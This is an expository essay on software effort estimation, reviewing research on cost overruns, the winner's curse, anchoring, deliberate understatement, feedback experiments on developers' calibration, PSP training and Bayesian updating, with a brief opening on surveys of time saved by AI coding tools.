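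Developers' reports of time saved can be stable or change quickly. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and both times 69% thought they were spending less time on their work overall. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers surveys by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Many developers may have revised an inflated belief, but unless the same people answered both times, the drop could also reflect a change in who responded.

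A developer who correctly judges how much of her own time AI saves can still misjudge its effect on the project. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose by more than output did. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The person who wrote the code with AI may never see this extra work if a colleague does the review. The question about hours saved in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

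Giving everyone the same task can supply the missing comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study does not show how much time either model saves over working without AI. Each participant also used only one of the models, so they could learn how much difference it made only if METR told them.

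## How inaccurate are effort estimates, and are they sincere?

Surveys suggest that large errors in effort estimates are common and that most are underestimates. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60% to 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, with average overruns of 30% to 40%. Gruschke and Jørgensen cite the same range and add that accuracy had not improved in 10 to 20 years.

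Practitioners also underestimate how uncertain their estimates are. In earlier studies that Gruschke and Jørgensen cite, project leaders' 90% prediction intervals contained the actual value only 60% to 70% of the time, so the intervals missed three to four times as often as the leaders expected.

Some of the inaccuracy arises because software projects are hard to predict. Gruschke and Jørgensen compare them with buildings in Hong Kong, where a simple model using only floor area and height predicted costs with a maximum error below 7%. Similar models for software, built from about as many past projects, had an average error of 44%. Estimators should therefore expect their estimates to be wrong often, and give wider intervals instead of being 90% sure of narrow ones.

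### A few extreme overruns

In newer data, by contrast, the typical IT project cost about as much as estimated. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, including 4,677 with both estimated and actual costs. Among those 4,677, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. The mean ratio was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%.

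A few projects account for the difference. In the worst case, a minor job to customise a workflow had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. That project alone adds six percentage points to the sample's average overrun.

For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the ratios roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. With the exponent that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, the share of these projects that exceed a ratio x is

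P(ratio > x | ratio > 2) = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

About 41% of these projects should therefore cost more than four times their estimate, and 12% more than ten times. The actual share above ten times is even higher than this formula predicts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a fault in one component sets off faults in dependent components, and their simulation shows that this could produce such a pattern.

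Only 495 projects, about 11%, were in this group. A manager whose projects resemble the sample could run ten of them and still have a one-in-three chance of never seeing a cost double. If she never saw it happen, she would have little reason from her own experience to plan for it, and she would not be ignoring any evidence.

The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted shared data, and abandoned projects are missing. The size of the overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years.

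### The Standish Group's figure

Poor surveys distort the picture too. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken show that the Standish Group's own publications described its 189% figure both as an overrun of 189% and as a cost of 189% of the estimate, and were inconsistent about whether it included cancelled projects. The firm may also have counted projects that came in under budget as having an overrun of zero. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected the projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving its business away.

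Standish's later surveys reported much lower averages: 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998, 45% for 2000 and 43% for 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that the industry improved so quickly and see the drop as a reason to distrust Standish's method. According to InfoQ, the drop between 1994 and 1996 also worried the firm's founder, Jim Johnson, who held back the 1996 survey while he investigated. He pointed to changes in software development in the mid-1990s.

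An inflated benchmark can make a bad result look acceptable. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. A report on the project's performance described the overrun as not so bad because it was below the industry average of 189%. People who judge their own results this way have little reason to change how they estimate.

The more modest figures have weaknesses too. Jørgensen and Moløkken compare Standish's number with three surveys published between 1984 and 1992, in which the average overrun was 33% or 34%. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues list a cost overrun of 66.7% for what appears to be the same 1984 survey. "About 30%" is a reasonable but imprecise summary of the older surveys, and it gives little information about any particular project.

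### Small tasks and relevant experience

People tend to underestimate large jobs but not small ones. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a review of research on estimates of working time, found no general tendency towards optimism. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or too high, while projects of at least 100 work-hours had a median overrun of about 20%. Larger projects have more parts that an estimator can forget. A developer who averages her errors over many small tasks and a few big ones could conclude that she has no bias, and then underestimate the next big one.

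More years in the job do not seem to make people's estimates much more accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen distinguish length of service from experience with similar work, which has a much clearer link to accuracy. People who have done a similar project before are better at identifying the activities it will require.

They also describe an experiment in which pianists predicted how long they would take to play various pieces. The predictions were 48% too high for pieces they had learned recently, 11% too high for pieces they knew well and 19% too low for those they knew extremely well. Beginners with about six months of experience showed the same pattern as players with about 11 years, so the errors depended on how well they knew the piece. Familiarity made the predictions more accurate overall but also turned overestimates into underestimates. Feedback on their times might have corrected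 this, but the pianists received none.

Confidence in one's own skill is also a poor guide. Gruschke and Jørgensen cite a study in which overconfidence was greater when at least one team member rated their own knowledge as very high. In another study they cite, the best predictor of someone's optimism was their optimism on earlier tasks, but using it to pick the more optimistic of two estimators would still give the wrong answer a third of the time.

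### The lowest bid

This assumes that an estimate expresses what someone believes, but in commercial projects it may be a price meant to win a contract. Overruns can also occur when every bidder is sincere. Suppose three firms would each need 100 hours for a job and estimate 70, 100 and 130 hours. Their estimates are right on average, but if the client picks the lowest, the project will overrun by 43%. Economists call this the winner's curse.

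In practice, a low estimate may also come from a firm that really does work faster. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula that allows for this:

expected shortfall = (1 − ρ × s₁ ÷ s₂) × (1 − w)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of actual and estimated effort, and w is the winning estimate divided by the average estimate. In his example, the correlation is 0.6, estimates vary twice as much as actual effort, and the client chooses an estimate that is half the average:

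(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35

This 35% is a share of the average estimate. If the average is 1,000 hours, the winner has estimated 500 and should expect to spend 850. That is 70% over its own estimate, even though the bidders as a group are unbiased.

A field study shows how large the effect might be. Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* describes how researchers invited 35 companies to bid for the same software project and hired four. The three they chose at least partly on price overran by 130% to 174%, while the one they chose mainly for its competence overran by 15%. With only four companies, some of this difference could be luck.

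Companies with documented experience of similar projects bid about 60% more on average than those without it, which suggests that some of the less experienced companies did not understand how much work the project involved. Smaller and younger companies may also have bid low on purpose to gain a first client in the field, but a substantial difference remained after Jørgensen adjusted for company size and other factors. A low bid can still be accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe another project, with seven bidders, in which the lowest estimate was 18% of the median. It came from the most competent company, which finished on time and within its estimate.

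Because of the winner's curse, records of completed projects may keep showing overruns even when companies learn from their mistakes. A company that overruns and then raises its estimates may lose the next contract to a more optimistic competitor, so its revised estimates may not appear in the data.

### The client's number

A client can also influence an estimate without asking for a low one, because people's judgements tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This effect is called anchoring. In the best-known experiment, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, participants spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

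According to Jørgensen, the client's budget can have the same effect in software projects. He and his colleagues also found that developers gave much lower estimates for a task when the description called it a "minor extension" than when it called the same task new functionality. People usually don't realise that such information has affected them, and warning them does not help much.

An anchored estimate can be sincere and still have little to do with how long past projects took. A developer who sees a budget of 200 hours might estimate 220, even if she has learned from her past projects and would have estimated 300 without seeing the budget.

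### Deliberate understatement

People sometimes give estimates they don't believe. Magazinius and Feldt (2011), in *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, asked 48 practitioners at eight companies how often they had seen evidence of various behaviours, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The table shows some of the answers.

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People expect the first estimate to match the final result | 3.7 |
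| Estimators overlook tasks and risks | 3.5 |
| People raise estimates to make sure they do not overspend | 3.2 |
| Managers order estimates that are too low | 3.0 |
| People lower estimates to sell an idea | 2.5 |
| People distort estimates to secure jobs | 1.7 |

Respondents reported padding at least as often as orders to estimate low, and they reported overlooked tasks, an honest mistake, more often than either. These frequencies are respondents' impressions rather than counts, and 29 of the responses came from a single contractor where only 17% of those asked replied. Still, a low estimate in a project plan may come from the manager rather than the developer. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite another small survey in which 66% of IT professionals reported lying in connection with estimates of cost or time.

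Public projects offer a stronger motive to underestimate costs, because the people who make the forecast may benefit from the project without paying for it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite the 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer. The local county, which would pay little of the cost, forecast about €100 million, but the Games cost nearly €1 billion. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also quote a transport planner who told an interviewer, "You will often, as a planner, know the real costs."

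Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* that projects can overrun on average even when the forecasting errors are unbiased, because of how projects are selected. They took 461 proposed road and rail investments in Sweden and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added unbiased random errors to create forecasts, then selected the 100 projects that appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly 30%, the selected projects overran by about 15% on average. At 0.5, the average overrun was about 30%. This result undermines an argument that Bent Flyvbjerg, first author on the IT study, has made in work on transport projects, that a persistent bias must come from deception because honest errors would be spread more evenly around zero.

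This simulation included no deception, yet it produced overruns as large as many that researchers have found in real projects. Stricter selection makes the overruns larger, because a project then needs a more optimistic forecast to be selected. Eliasson and Fosgerau argue that average overruns of this size cannot prove that planners lie, though they do not claim that planners never do.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite data on 31 large Norwegian road projects. The average overrun was zero compared with the budgets set when work began, but 53% compared with the early forecasts that parliament used to decide whether to go ahead. At that early stage, planners who wanted approval had most to gain from understating the cost, but parliament was also most likely to select projects whose forecasts were accidentally low. The pattern therefore fits both deliberate understatement and the selection of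 projects with honest but low forecasts.

In a doctoral thesis, Moløkken-Østvold (2004) concludes that software projects for public clients are likely to overrun more than comparable private ones. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, public projects also have a higher average ratio of actual to estimated cost, 2.1 against 1.4 for private projects. The medians, however, are 1.0 and 0.9, so the typical public project cost about as much as estimated. If public bodies had routinely understated the budgets in this sample, the typical public project should have gone over budget. The sample uses the estimate from the final business case, so understatement may still have been common in earlier forecasts.

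### The case for honest optimism

The best evidence that people sincerely underestimate effort comes from situations in which they gain nothing from a low estimate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which teams predicted the total working time they would need to build a Lego model. Teams of two needed 55% more than they predicted, and teams of four needed 75% more. The builders might have wanted to impress someone, but students from another university, who only had to judge how long the teams would take, were even more optimistic about the larger teams. The teams of four needed 140% more time than these students predicted. The students had apparently considered the benefits of having more people but forgotten the effort of coordinating them.

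In another experiment, people predicted how long they would take to fold paper, and some could earn money by finishing quickly. Those people predicted shorter times than the others but took about as long. The reward was for speed, so they had no reason to give a prediction they did not believe.

Confidence is harder to interpret. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that people see someone who gives a wide interval as less competent, so a project leader may give a narrow one to look competent. The ten Norwegian consultants had less reason to do this because they already had the work and gave their probabilities to researchers. Most were still overconfident, but they too may have wanted to look competent.

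So people do sincerely underestimate effort, at least on larger jobs and when they don't know the work well. Nobody knows what share of overruns in industry this explains. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen accept that deception occurs, but find little evidence that it is the main cause of low time estimates.

### Which data can show a failure to revise

If clients keep choosing the lowest bids and governments keep choosing the most promising forecasts, average overruns could stay the same for decades even if every estimator improved. New people also enter the industry all the time. Decades of similar overruns therefore do not prove that practitioners fail to learn, and winning bids and approved public budgets are particularly poor evidence of what they believe. The interval hit rates are better evidence of overconfidence, but a single round of intervals cannot show whether anyone learned from an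 earlier round.

A more useful study would follow the same people over time and have them estimate their own tasks before they see a budget, when nothing depends on the answer. It would also need to include every task, not just those approved because they looked cheap. A company could collect similar data by asking its developers for a private estimate before each bid. If the private estimates rose after an overrun while the bids stayed low, the developers would have revised their beliefs, but the company would have chosen not to act on them.

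## Do developers estimate better after seeing their own errors?

Besides the ten consultants, Gruschke and Jørgensen studied five students, whose results show more clearly whether people lower their confidence after seeing their errors.

### Five students

The researchers advertised at the University of Oslo for skilled Java programmers and hired the five students who looked best. Over five working days, each student wrote between 14 and 18 small programs, such as a juke box that plays an audio file once or in a loop. Before each task, the student estimated how long it would take and gave the probability that the actual time would fall within each of three ranges around the estimate. After finishing, the student compared the actual time with the estimate and commented on the difference before receiving the next task. The students knew from the first day that the researchers wanted to see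 whether their probabilities would improve.

The tasks were independent, and the students' estimates did not get more accurate with practice. The students could therefore become better calibrated only by changing their probabilities. The table shows their averages for the 12 tasks that all five completed, leaving out the middle two.

| Range (share of the estimate) | Confidence, first five tasks | Hit rate, first five tasks | Confidence, last five tasks | Hit rate, last five tasks |
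|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–110% | 50% | 16% | 43% | 8% |
| 60–150% | 82% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| 50–200% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 88% |

Each hit rate is based on 25 results, so the fall from 16% to 8% is a drop from four hits to two and may well be chance. The students' confidence in the narrow range fell by 7 percentage points, which was far too little, as they were still overconfident by 35 points on the last five tasks. If they had used their early hit rate of 16% as their probability, they would have been overconfident by 8 points.

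Individual students differed from these averages. Gruschke and Jørgensen tracked each student's overconfidence over successive groups of five tasks and saw signs of learning in three of the five students. One of the other two became more overconfident about the narrow range, by as much as 70 percentage points at the end. The researchers call this weak evidence because each point on their graphs is based on only five tasks.

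### Ten professionals

The professionals had only five tasks. Their confidence in the narrow range rose slightly, and their confidence in the wider ranges hardly changed. Between the first three tasks and the last two, the hit rate for the middle range rose from 50% to 70%, while confidence went from 80% to 81%. For the widest range, the hit rate rose from 60% to 80% and confidence fell from 94% to 91%.

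The table compares four of the ten developers.

| Developer | Range | Results inside | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90–110% | 0 of 5 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 90–110% | 0 of 5 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| I | 90–110% | 0 of 5 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| F | 90–110% | 2 of 5 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A | 60–150% | 2 of 5 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
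| F | 60–150% | 2 of 5 | 75% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 50% |

Five of the ten developers, including developers A, B and I, never hit the narrow range, but their average confidence in it rose from 64% on the first task to 75% on the last. A run of misses should have lowered their confidence, though how far depends on what they believed beforehand. If they thought they had improved, their last two results did not support this, because those missed too.

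Developer F had as many hits in the middle range as Developer A, but he lowered his confidence from 75% to 50%. He told the researchers that he had become "more humble" about his ability to estimate accurately. But his confidence did not match his results in every range. He gave the narrow range a probability of 5% to 20%, although it contained two of his five results. His confidence in the widest range fell from 90% to 50% before recovering to 70%, although it contained four of the five. With so few tasks, it is hard to tell whether he learned from the feedback or overreacted to it.

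Developers C and E were reasonably well calibrated for the narrow and middle ranges from the start. They may have learned this in earlier work, but they were also the two fastest programmers and may have run into fewer unexpected problems.

Gruschke and Jørgensen conclude that three of the five students improved their probabilities, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals. They suggest that the professionals had too few tasks to learn from. They also argue that people will learn even less on large projects, where feedback arrives months later and is harder to compare with the original estimate. This seems likely, but the developers may also have cared more about writing good programs than about giving accurate probabilities, so the results don't show what people could learn if calibration were one of their main goals.

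### Counting hits or going by feel

The researchers identified three strategies from the developers' comments, interviews and chosen probabilities. Some developers compared their confidence with the share of earlier results that had fallen inside the range. Others recalled one or two similar tasks and expected an error of about the same size. The rest relied on intuition. Developer J, for example, wrote about whether his solution would work and did not mention his earlier results.

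Explicit strategies, meaning counting hits or recalling similar tasks, seemed to work better. Five of the six developers with the most realistic or most improved probabilities used them, compared with two of the other nine. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. But the classification was partly circular, because when in doubt, the researchers looked at whether large errors had led a developer to lower his confidence, which is close to the learning they were trying to explain. To reduce this problem, one of them classified the strategies without knowing how realistic the probabilities had been.

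People's own accounts of their strategy were not always reliable. The student whose overconfidence reached 70 points said his assessments were about 90% analysis and 10% gut feeling, but the researchers found no sign that feedback had affected his probabilities.

Using past hit rates to set probabilities also works badly when someone's estimates are improving. Gruschke and Jørgensen found that it would have made the students' probabilities more realistic on average, but not the professionals'. If the professionals had all used their early 7% hit rate for the narrow range as their probability on the last two tasks, they would have been underconfident by 28 percentage points, about as much as they were actually overconfident.

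Developers can also miscount their hits and misses. The interviews showed that students usually counted a near miss as a hit, such as when a task took five minutes longer than the range allowed. They also frequently dismissed very large overruns as exceptions with no lesson for later tasks.

Suppose a student estimates 100 minutes for each of ten tasks. Two take between 90 and 110 minutes, three take 115, four take 130 and one takes 300. Her hit rate for the narrow range is 20%. But if she counts the three near misses as hits and ignores the 300-minute task, she has five hits out of nine, or 56%. She could conclude from her own record that a confidence level of 50% is slightly cautious.

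### Thirty minutes of reflection

Developers who only see their errors may not take the time to think about them, so Jørgensen and Gruschke tested whether structured reviews would help in their 2009 experiment. They hired 20 professionals with an average of seven years' experience and split them by coin toss into two groups of ten. Everyone estimated and completed the same five changes to a web-based system. *How much does feedback and performance review improve software development effort estimation?*, Gruschke's early abstract of the experiment, describes the control group as having "only on-the-job feedback".

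After each task, the developers in the other group saw their estimate, the actual time, their average error so far and whether the actual time fell within each of the three ranges. They then spent at least 30 minutes writing about why their estimates were wrong, how realistic their probabilities had been and what they would do differently. They seem to have taken this seriously, writing about 1,000 words each over the five sessions.

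The reviews made no measurable difference to accuracy. On tasks 2 to 5, the median unsigned relative error was 50% with reviews and 49% without them (p = 0.88). The table gives the medians for each task. A negative signed error means the estimate was too high.

| Task | Unsigned error, with reviews | Unsigned error, without | Signed error, with reviews | Signed error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
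| 2 | 70% | 60% | −70% | −60% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Developers without such reviews improved just as much as those with them. A company that introduced the reviews for everyone might therefore see errors fall from 70% to 30% and wrongly credit the reviews.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With ten people in each group, the researchers had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The control group also stated probabilities, described how they had arrived at them and recorded their hours, which is more than many developers do at work. The experiment therefore shows little about how reviews compare with no feedback at all. Jørgensen and Gruschke cite a 1998 study by Ohlsson, Wohlin and Regnell that compared people with and without explicit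 feedback on their estimates and found no improvement in accuracy either.

The developers wrote down sensible lessons. They planned to allow more time for testing and documentation, read specifications more carefully and expect unexpected problems. But they wrote almost nothing about being less sure. When the form asked why their probabilities had been unrealistic, they nearly always explained why the estimate had been wrong instead. One developer gave the narrow range a probability of about 50% on each of the first three tasks and learned that all three results fell outside it. He typically changed his confidence little or not at all and concentrated on improving his estimates.

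An engineer at the space research centre in *Learning From Software Failures* took a similarly narrow view of a failure, saying the lesson would be "to fix this issue". Such a fix can be worthwhile, but people can make it without reconsidering how often such problems occur.

The reviews did not make the developers' confidence more realistic either. The groups differed most clearly in the middle range, where developers with reviews were more overconfident (p = 0.1).

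Perhaps the developers did not act on their lessons, or the control group learned the same things without writing them down. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The researchers counted references to earlier experience in the developers' descriptions of how they estimated, and found no large difference between the groups. Gruschke also suggests that developers may have cared more about looking skilled than about estimating well, and that those with reviews may have overestimated how much they had learned.

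In the experiment, reviews added no measurable benefit to learning on the job. Menzies and colleagues, as well as later papers, cite it for a different claim, that experts rarely use past lessons.

### The same ten people

The ten professionals in the first paper appear to be the control group in the second. Both groups made the same five changes to the same system. On the first task, both had an average confidence of 52%, 77% and 96% in the three ranges. Their hit rates are also compatible.

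If so, the two papers cover 20 professionals, not 30. The improvement in the control group's estimates is then the same one the first paper reported, so it does not confirm the earlier finding. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment since.

The papers even describe these ten people differently. The first finds a strong tendency towards optimism, because the median error was positive for eight of them. The second calls the control group's estimates unbiased, because the group's median signed error over tasks 2 to 5 was zero. But the estimates for task 2 were much too high and those for task 3 much too low (see the table above), so a median close to zero does not mean that the individual estimates were realistic.

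The second paper also measures overconfidence as a ratio instead of a difference:

overconfidence ratio = (average confidence − hit rate) ÷ hit rate

On task 1, the control group had an average confidence of 52% in the narrow range and a hit rate of 20%. Its overconfidence was therefore 32 percentage points, or 1.6 as a ratio to the hit rate. For the widest range, confidence was 96% and the hit rate was 90%, so the ratio should be 0.07. The 2009 article gives 0.7, which seems to be a misprint.

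This ratio is undefined for Developer A in the narrow range because his hit rate was zero. The article's main comparison between the groups appears to use plain differences instead. The article's error sizes for task 1 are identical to those for task 2 and do not fit its other task 1 data. They are probably a copying mistake, so they cannot show whether the two groups were equally accurate before the first review.

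### From optimism to pessimism

Errors swung widely from one task to the next. The control group's median signed error was −60% on task 2, which corresponds to an estimate 1.6 times as long as the work took, and 60% on task 3, which corresponds to work that took two and a half times as long as estimated. Jørgensen and Gruschke suspect that developers overreacted to the task they had just finished. Most had underestimated task 1, so they may have raised their estimates too much for task 2 and then lowered them too much for task 3.

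The tasks themselves could also explain this pattern, because everyone did them in the same order. Task 2 involved supporting a type of data that the system already partly handled, so it may have been easier than it looked. Task 3 may have been harder. Giving the developers the tasks in different orders would have helped separate these explanations.

Comparing the groups avoids this problem because both did the same tasks. The median change in signed relative error from one task to the next was 80 percentage points for developers with reviews and 60 for those without. Reviews may have encouraged developers to overreact, but the researchers consider the evidence weak.

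Developers' confidence also seems to have depended on their latest result. Gruschke and Jørgensen noticed that an accurate estimate sometimes made a developer more confident about the next one. But an unusually accurate estimate is partly luck, so the next is likely to be less accurate, an effect called regression towards the mean. Developers who gain confidence from a lucky estimate will therefore tend to be most confident just before a larger error.

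This may help explain why most of the professionals could not tell which of their estimates were reliable. Their confidence was usually either unrelated to the size of their errors or slightly higher when the errors were larger. This may be partly because the tasks were similar. In an earlier study of 70 more varied, real projects, higher confidence went with smaller errors, though the correlation was only −0.26.

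If developers did overreact, they were revising their beliefs after each task, but giving too much weight to the latest result and too little to earlier ones.

### Judging someone else's estimates

In a follow-up, 83 professionals (81 in Gruschke's early abstract) at a seminar on estimation judged the estimates of the original 20 developers. The researchers randomly assigned each professional to one developer and showed them that developer's estimates, actual hours and errors for tasks 1 to 3. The professionals then saw the developer's estimate for task 4 and gave a probability for each of the three ranges. After learning the result, they did the same for task 5.

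The table shows the overconfidence ratios. A ratio of 1.75 means average confidence was 2.75 times the hit rate, and a negative ratio means underconfidence.

| Range | Task 4, own estimates | Task 4, others' estimates | Task 5, own estimates | Task 5, others' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–110% | 0.79 | −0.14 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| 60–150% | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 50–200% | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

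The outsiders were more realistic in every comparison. Jørgensen and Gruschke attribute this mainly to self-image. A developer who sees himself as skilled and predictable may be uncomfortable accepting a record that suggests otherwise, and can dismiss it by deciding that he has learned a lot since then or that the earlier tasks were different. An outsider has no such reason to explain the errors away. Since the outsiders had similar experience and did better with the same kind of information, the researchers doubt that a poor grasp of probability was the main obstacle.

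This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate it from other possible explanations. People weren't randomly assigned to judge their own estimates or someone else's. The outsiders had chosen to attend a seminar on estimation, so they may have been more interested in the subject or more aware of how often estimates fail. They also saw the earlier results together in one place, whereas the control group had only its own records.

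Unlike the outsiders, the developers had typically spent about an hour analysing each task and had already changed the same code several times, which gave them reasons, good or bad, to expect a better result. They had also stated probabilities for three earlier tasks and may have wanted to remain consistent, while the outsiders started at task 4.

The outsiders may also have been generally more cautious without having learned more from the record. They gave lower probabilities throughout, and anyone who does that will look realistic next to someone overconfident. For the middle range on task 4, they were underconfident by nearly as much as the developers were overconfident.

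Developers may also have sounded sure to look competent. In an earlier study that Gruschke and Jørgensen cite, managers rated an overconfident developer as more skilled than a realistic one, even after learning that he was overconfident.

A better test would ask the same developers to judge their own estimates and a colleague's, in random order and with the same information about each. If they were more realistic about the colleague's estimates than about their own, that would make the self-image explanation much stronger. A similar question is whether surgeons learn more from colleagues' failures than from their own.

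### The Personal Software Process

The Personal Software Process (PSP), a training course Watts Humphrey introduced in 1995, gives developers more practice than five tasks and a few reviews. Shrikanth and colleagues used its records to test old beliefs about programming. Trainees predict how long a task will take, record the actual time and explain the difference. As the course goes on, they base their estimates on their own past data.

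In a 1997 study of 298 engineers, Hayes and Over reported a median 1.75-fold improvement in effort estimation. Wesslén repeated the study in *A Replicated Empirical Study of the Impact of the Methods* and also found improvements, including better estimates of program size. But both studies used data from people taking the course and had no comparison group, so the trainees might have improved just by writing one program after another.

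In *Improving Software Developer's Competence*, Abrahamsson, Kautz and colleagues (2013) found no improvement in time estimates among 58 students on three courses in Finland and Denmark, though the students' programs had fewer defects. *The Personal Software Process, Experiences from Denmark* (2019) covers the Danish course separately and reports better effort estimation, but this apparent gain did not appear in the combined data. The three-course study had no comparison group either. The assignments on its last course were also about twice as large as on the earlier ones, which may have made them harder to estimate.

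*A controlled experiment on the effects of PSP training* (Prechelt and Unger, 1999) compared 30 students who had taken a PSP course with 20 who had taken other programming courses. Each wrote a program that turned telephone numbers into words, which took between 3 and 50 hours. The PSP students' estimates of their working time tended to be somewhat more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for the average error, excluding students who gave up).

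The 1999 report nevertheless concludes that the PSP group was "clearly better" at estimating total working time. *An experiment measuring the effects of personal software process (PSP) training* (Prechelt and Unger, 2001), the later article on the experiment, is more cautious, reporting that PSP students were better at estimating their productivity but not their effort. The difference in productivity estimates was large. Half of the comparison group wrote less than a tenth of the lines of code per hour that they had expected.

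The researchers could not randomly assign students to the courses, and the comparison group included four highly capable students who had volunteered specifically to prove that PSP training did not make people better.

In a small test of confidence, the experiment also asked the students for a range that they were 90% sure would contain their working time. For about three quarters of them, the actual time fell outside the range. The PSP students tended to miss by less, although this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.20). Gruschke and Jørgensen wrote that they had found no results on whether PSP improves people's judgement of uncertainty. This experiment offers some, but each student gave only one range, after the training, so it cannot show how anyone's confidence changed.

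Many students may not have used what they had learned. Prechelt and Unger estimated, from their experience with about a hundred German students, that only a third would regularly use PSP techniques after the course. In the experiment, only ten of the PSP students handed in a record of their defects, although keeping one was part of their training. So the small difference between the groups is weak evidence about how much PSP helps someone who keeps using it.

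## How much should one project change a belief?

The developers in these experiments revised their beliefs too little only if their results justified a larger change. Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified change, given how sure someone was beforehand and how much luck affects a single project. The two calculations below, one for an estimate and one for a confidence level, use invented numbers.

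### Correcting an estimate

A developer wants to know her long-run bias, the average error she would make over a very large number of projects. Her best guess beforehand is m, with a variance of t² that expresses how unsure she is. Luck, such as a colleague falling ill, adds an error with variance s² to each project. If both follow a bell curve, her best guess after n projects with an average error of x is

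m + [nt² ÷ (nt² + s²)] × (x − m)

The fraction in square brackets is the weight she should give to her results. It rises towards 1 as she completes more projects and is lower when luck affects the results more.

The formula works best if she measures each error as the natural logarithm of actual time divided by estimated time. A job that takes twice her estimate then has an error of 0.69, and one that takes half of it has an error of −0.69, so the two cancel out.

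Let m be 0, t be 0.2 and s be 0.5. She has no reason to think she tends to err in one direction, and is about two-thirds sure that her long-run bias lies between −18% and +22%. Even without bias, about a third of her projects would take less than 61% or more than 165% of the estimate. Now one project overruns by 65%, an error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The weight is 0.04 ÷ 0.29, or 0.14, and her new best guess of her bias is 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. She should add about 7% to her next estimate.

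| Projects averaging a 65% overrun | Weight | Addition to her usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.89 | 56% |

With these numbers, a manager who would previously have estimated 100 hours for a job should now estimate 107, though such a small change might make her think she has learned nothing. If she knew less about her own bias beforehand, she should change her estimate more. If t were 0.5, the same overrun would justify adding 28%.

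It is hard to say how much luck matters in practice. In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke compared 20 developers' errors on three tasks with their errors on the next two. The developers were apparently the same ones as in the experiment on reviews. Of any two developers, the one who was more optimistic on the first three tasks was also more optimistic on the next two only 68% of the time. By a rough calculation, that fits an s about 1.4 times as large as t, not 2.5 times as in the example, and one 65% overrun would then justify adding about 18%. But everyone did the same tasks, so the comparison leaves out any difficulty that surprised them all, and luck probably matters more than this calculation suggests.

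### Lowering a confidence level

Suppose the developer is also 70% sure that each result will fall within 10% of her estimate, and that this belief is worth ten earlier tasks, with seven hits and three misses. She can then add new results to the count:

confidence = (earlier hits + new hits) ÷ (earlier tasks + new tasks)

One miss should lower her confidence to 64% (7 ÷ 11), and four misses in a row should lower it to 50% (7 ÷ 14).

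She could justify a smaller change only with more experience behind her. To be still 65% sure after four misses, she would need N earlier tasks such that

0.7N ÷ (N + 4) = 0.65

which gives N = 52. Few developers have a record of 52 comparable tasks, let alone one with a 70% hit rate. No amount of earlier experience would justify staying at exactly 70%, as Developer A did, without some other reason to expect better results. Four misses with a common cause should count as fewer than four, however, because they are partly the same piece of evidence.

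Sometimes a developer should lower her confidence without changing her estimates. If four projects take 165%, 61%, 165% and 61% of their estimates, the errors cancel out on the logarithmic scale and she has no bias to correct. But all four results fell outside the narrow range, so her confidence in that range should still drop from 70% to 50%.

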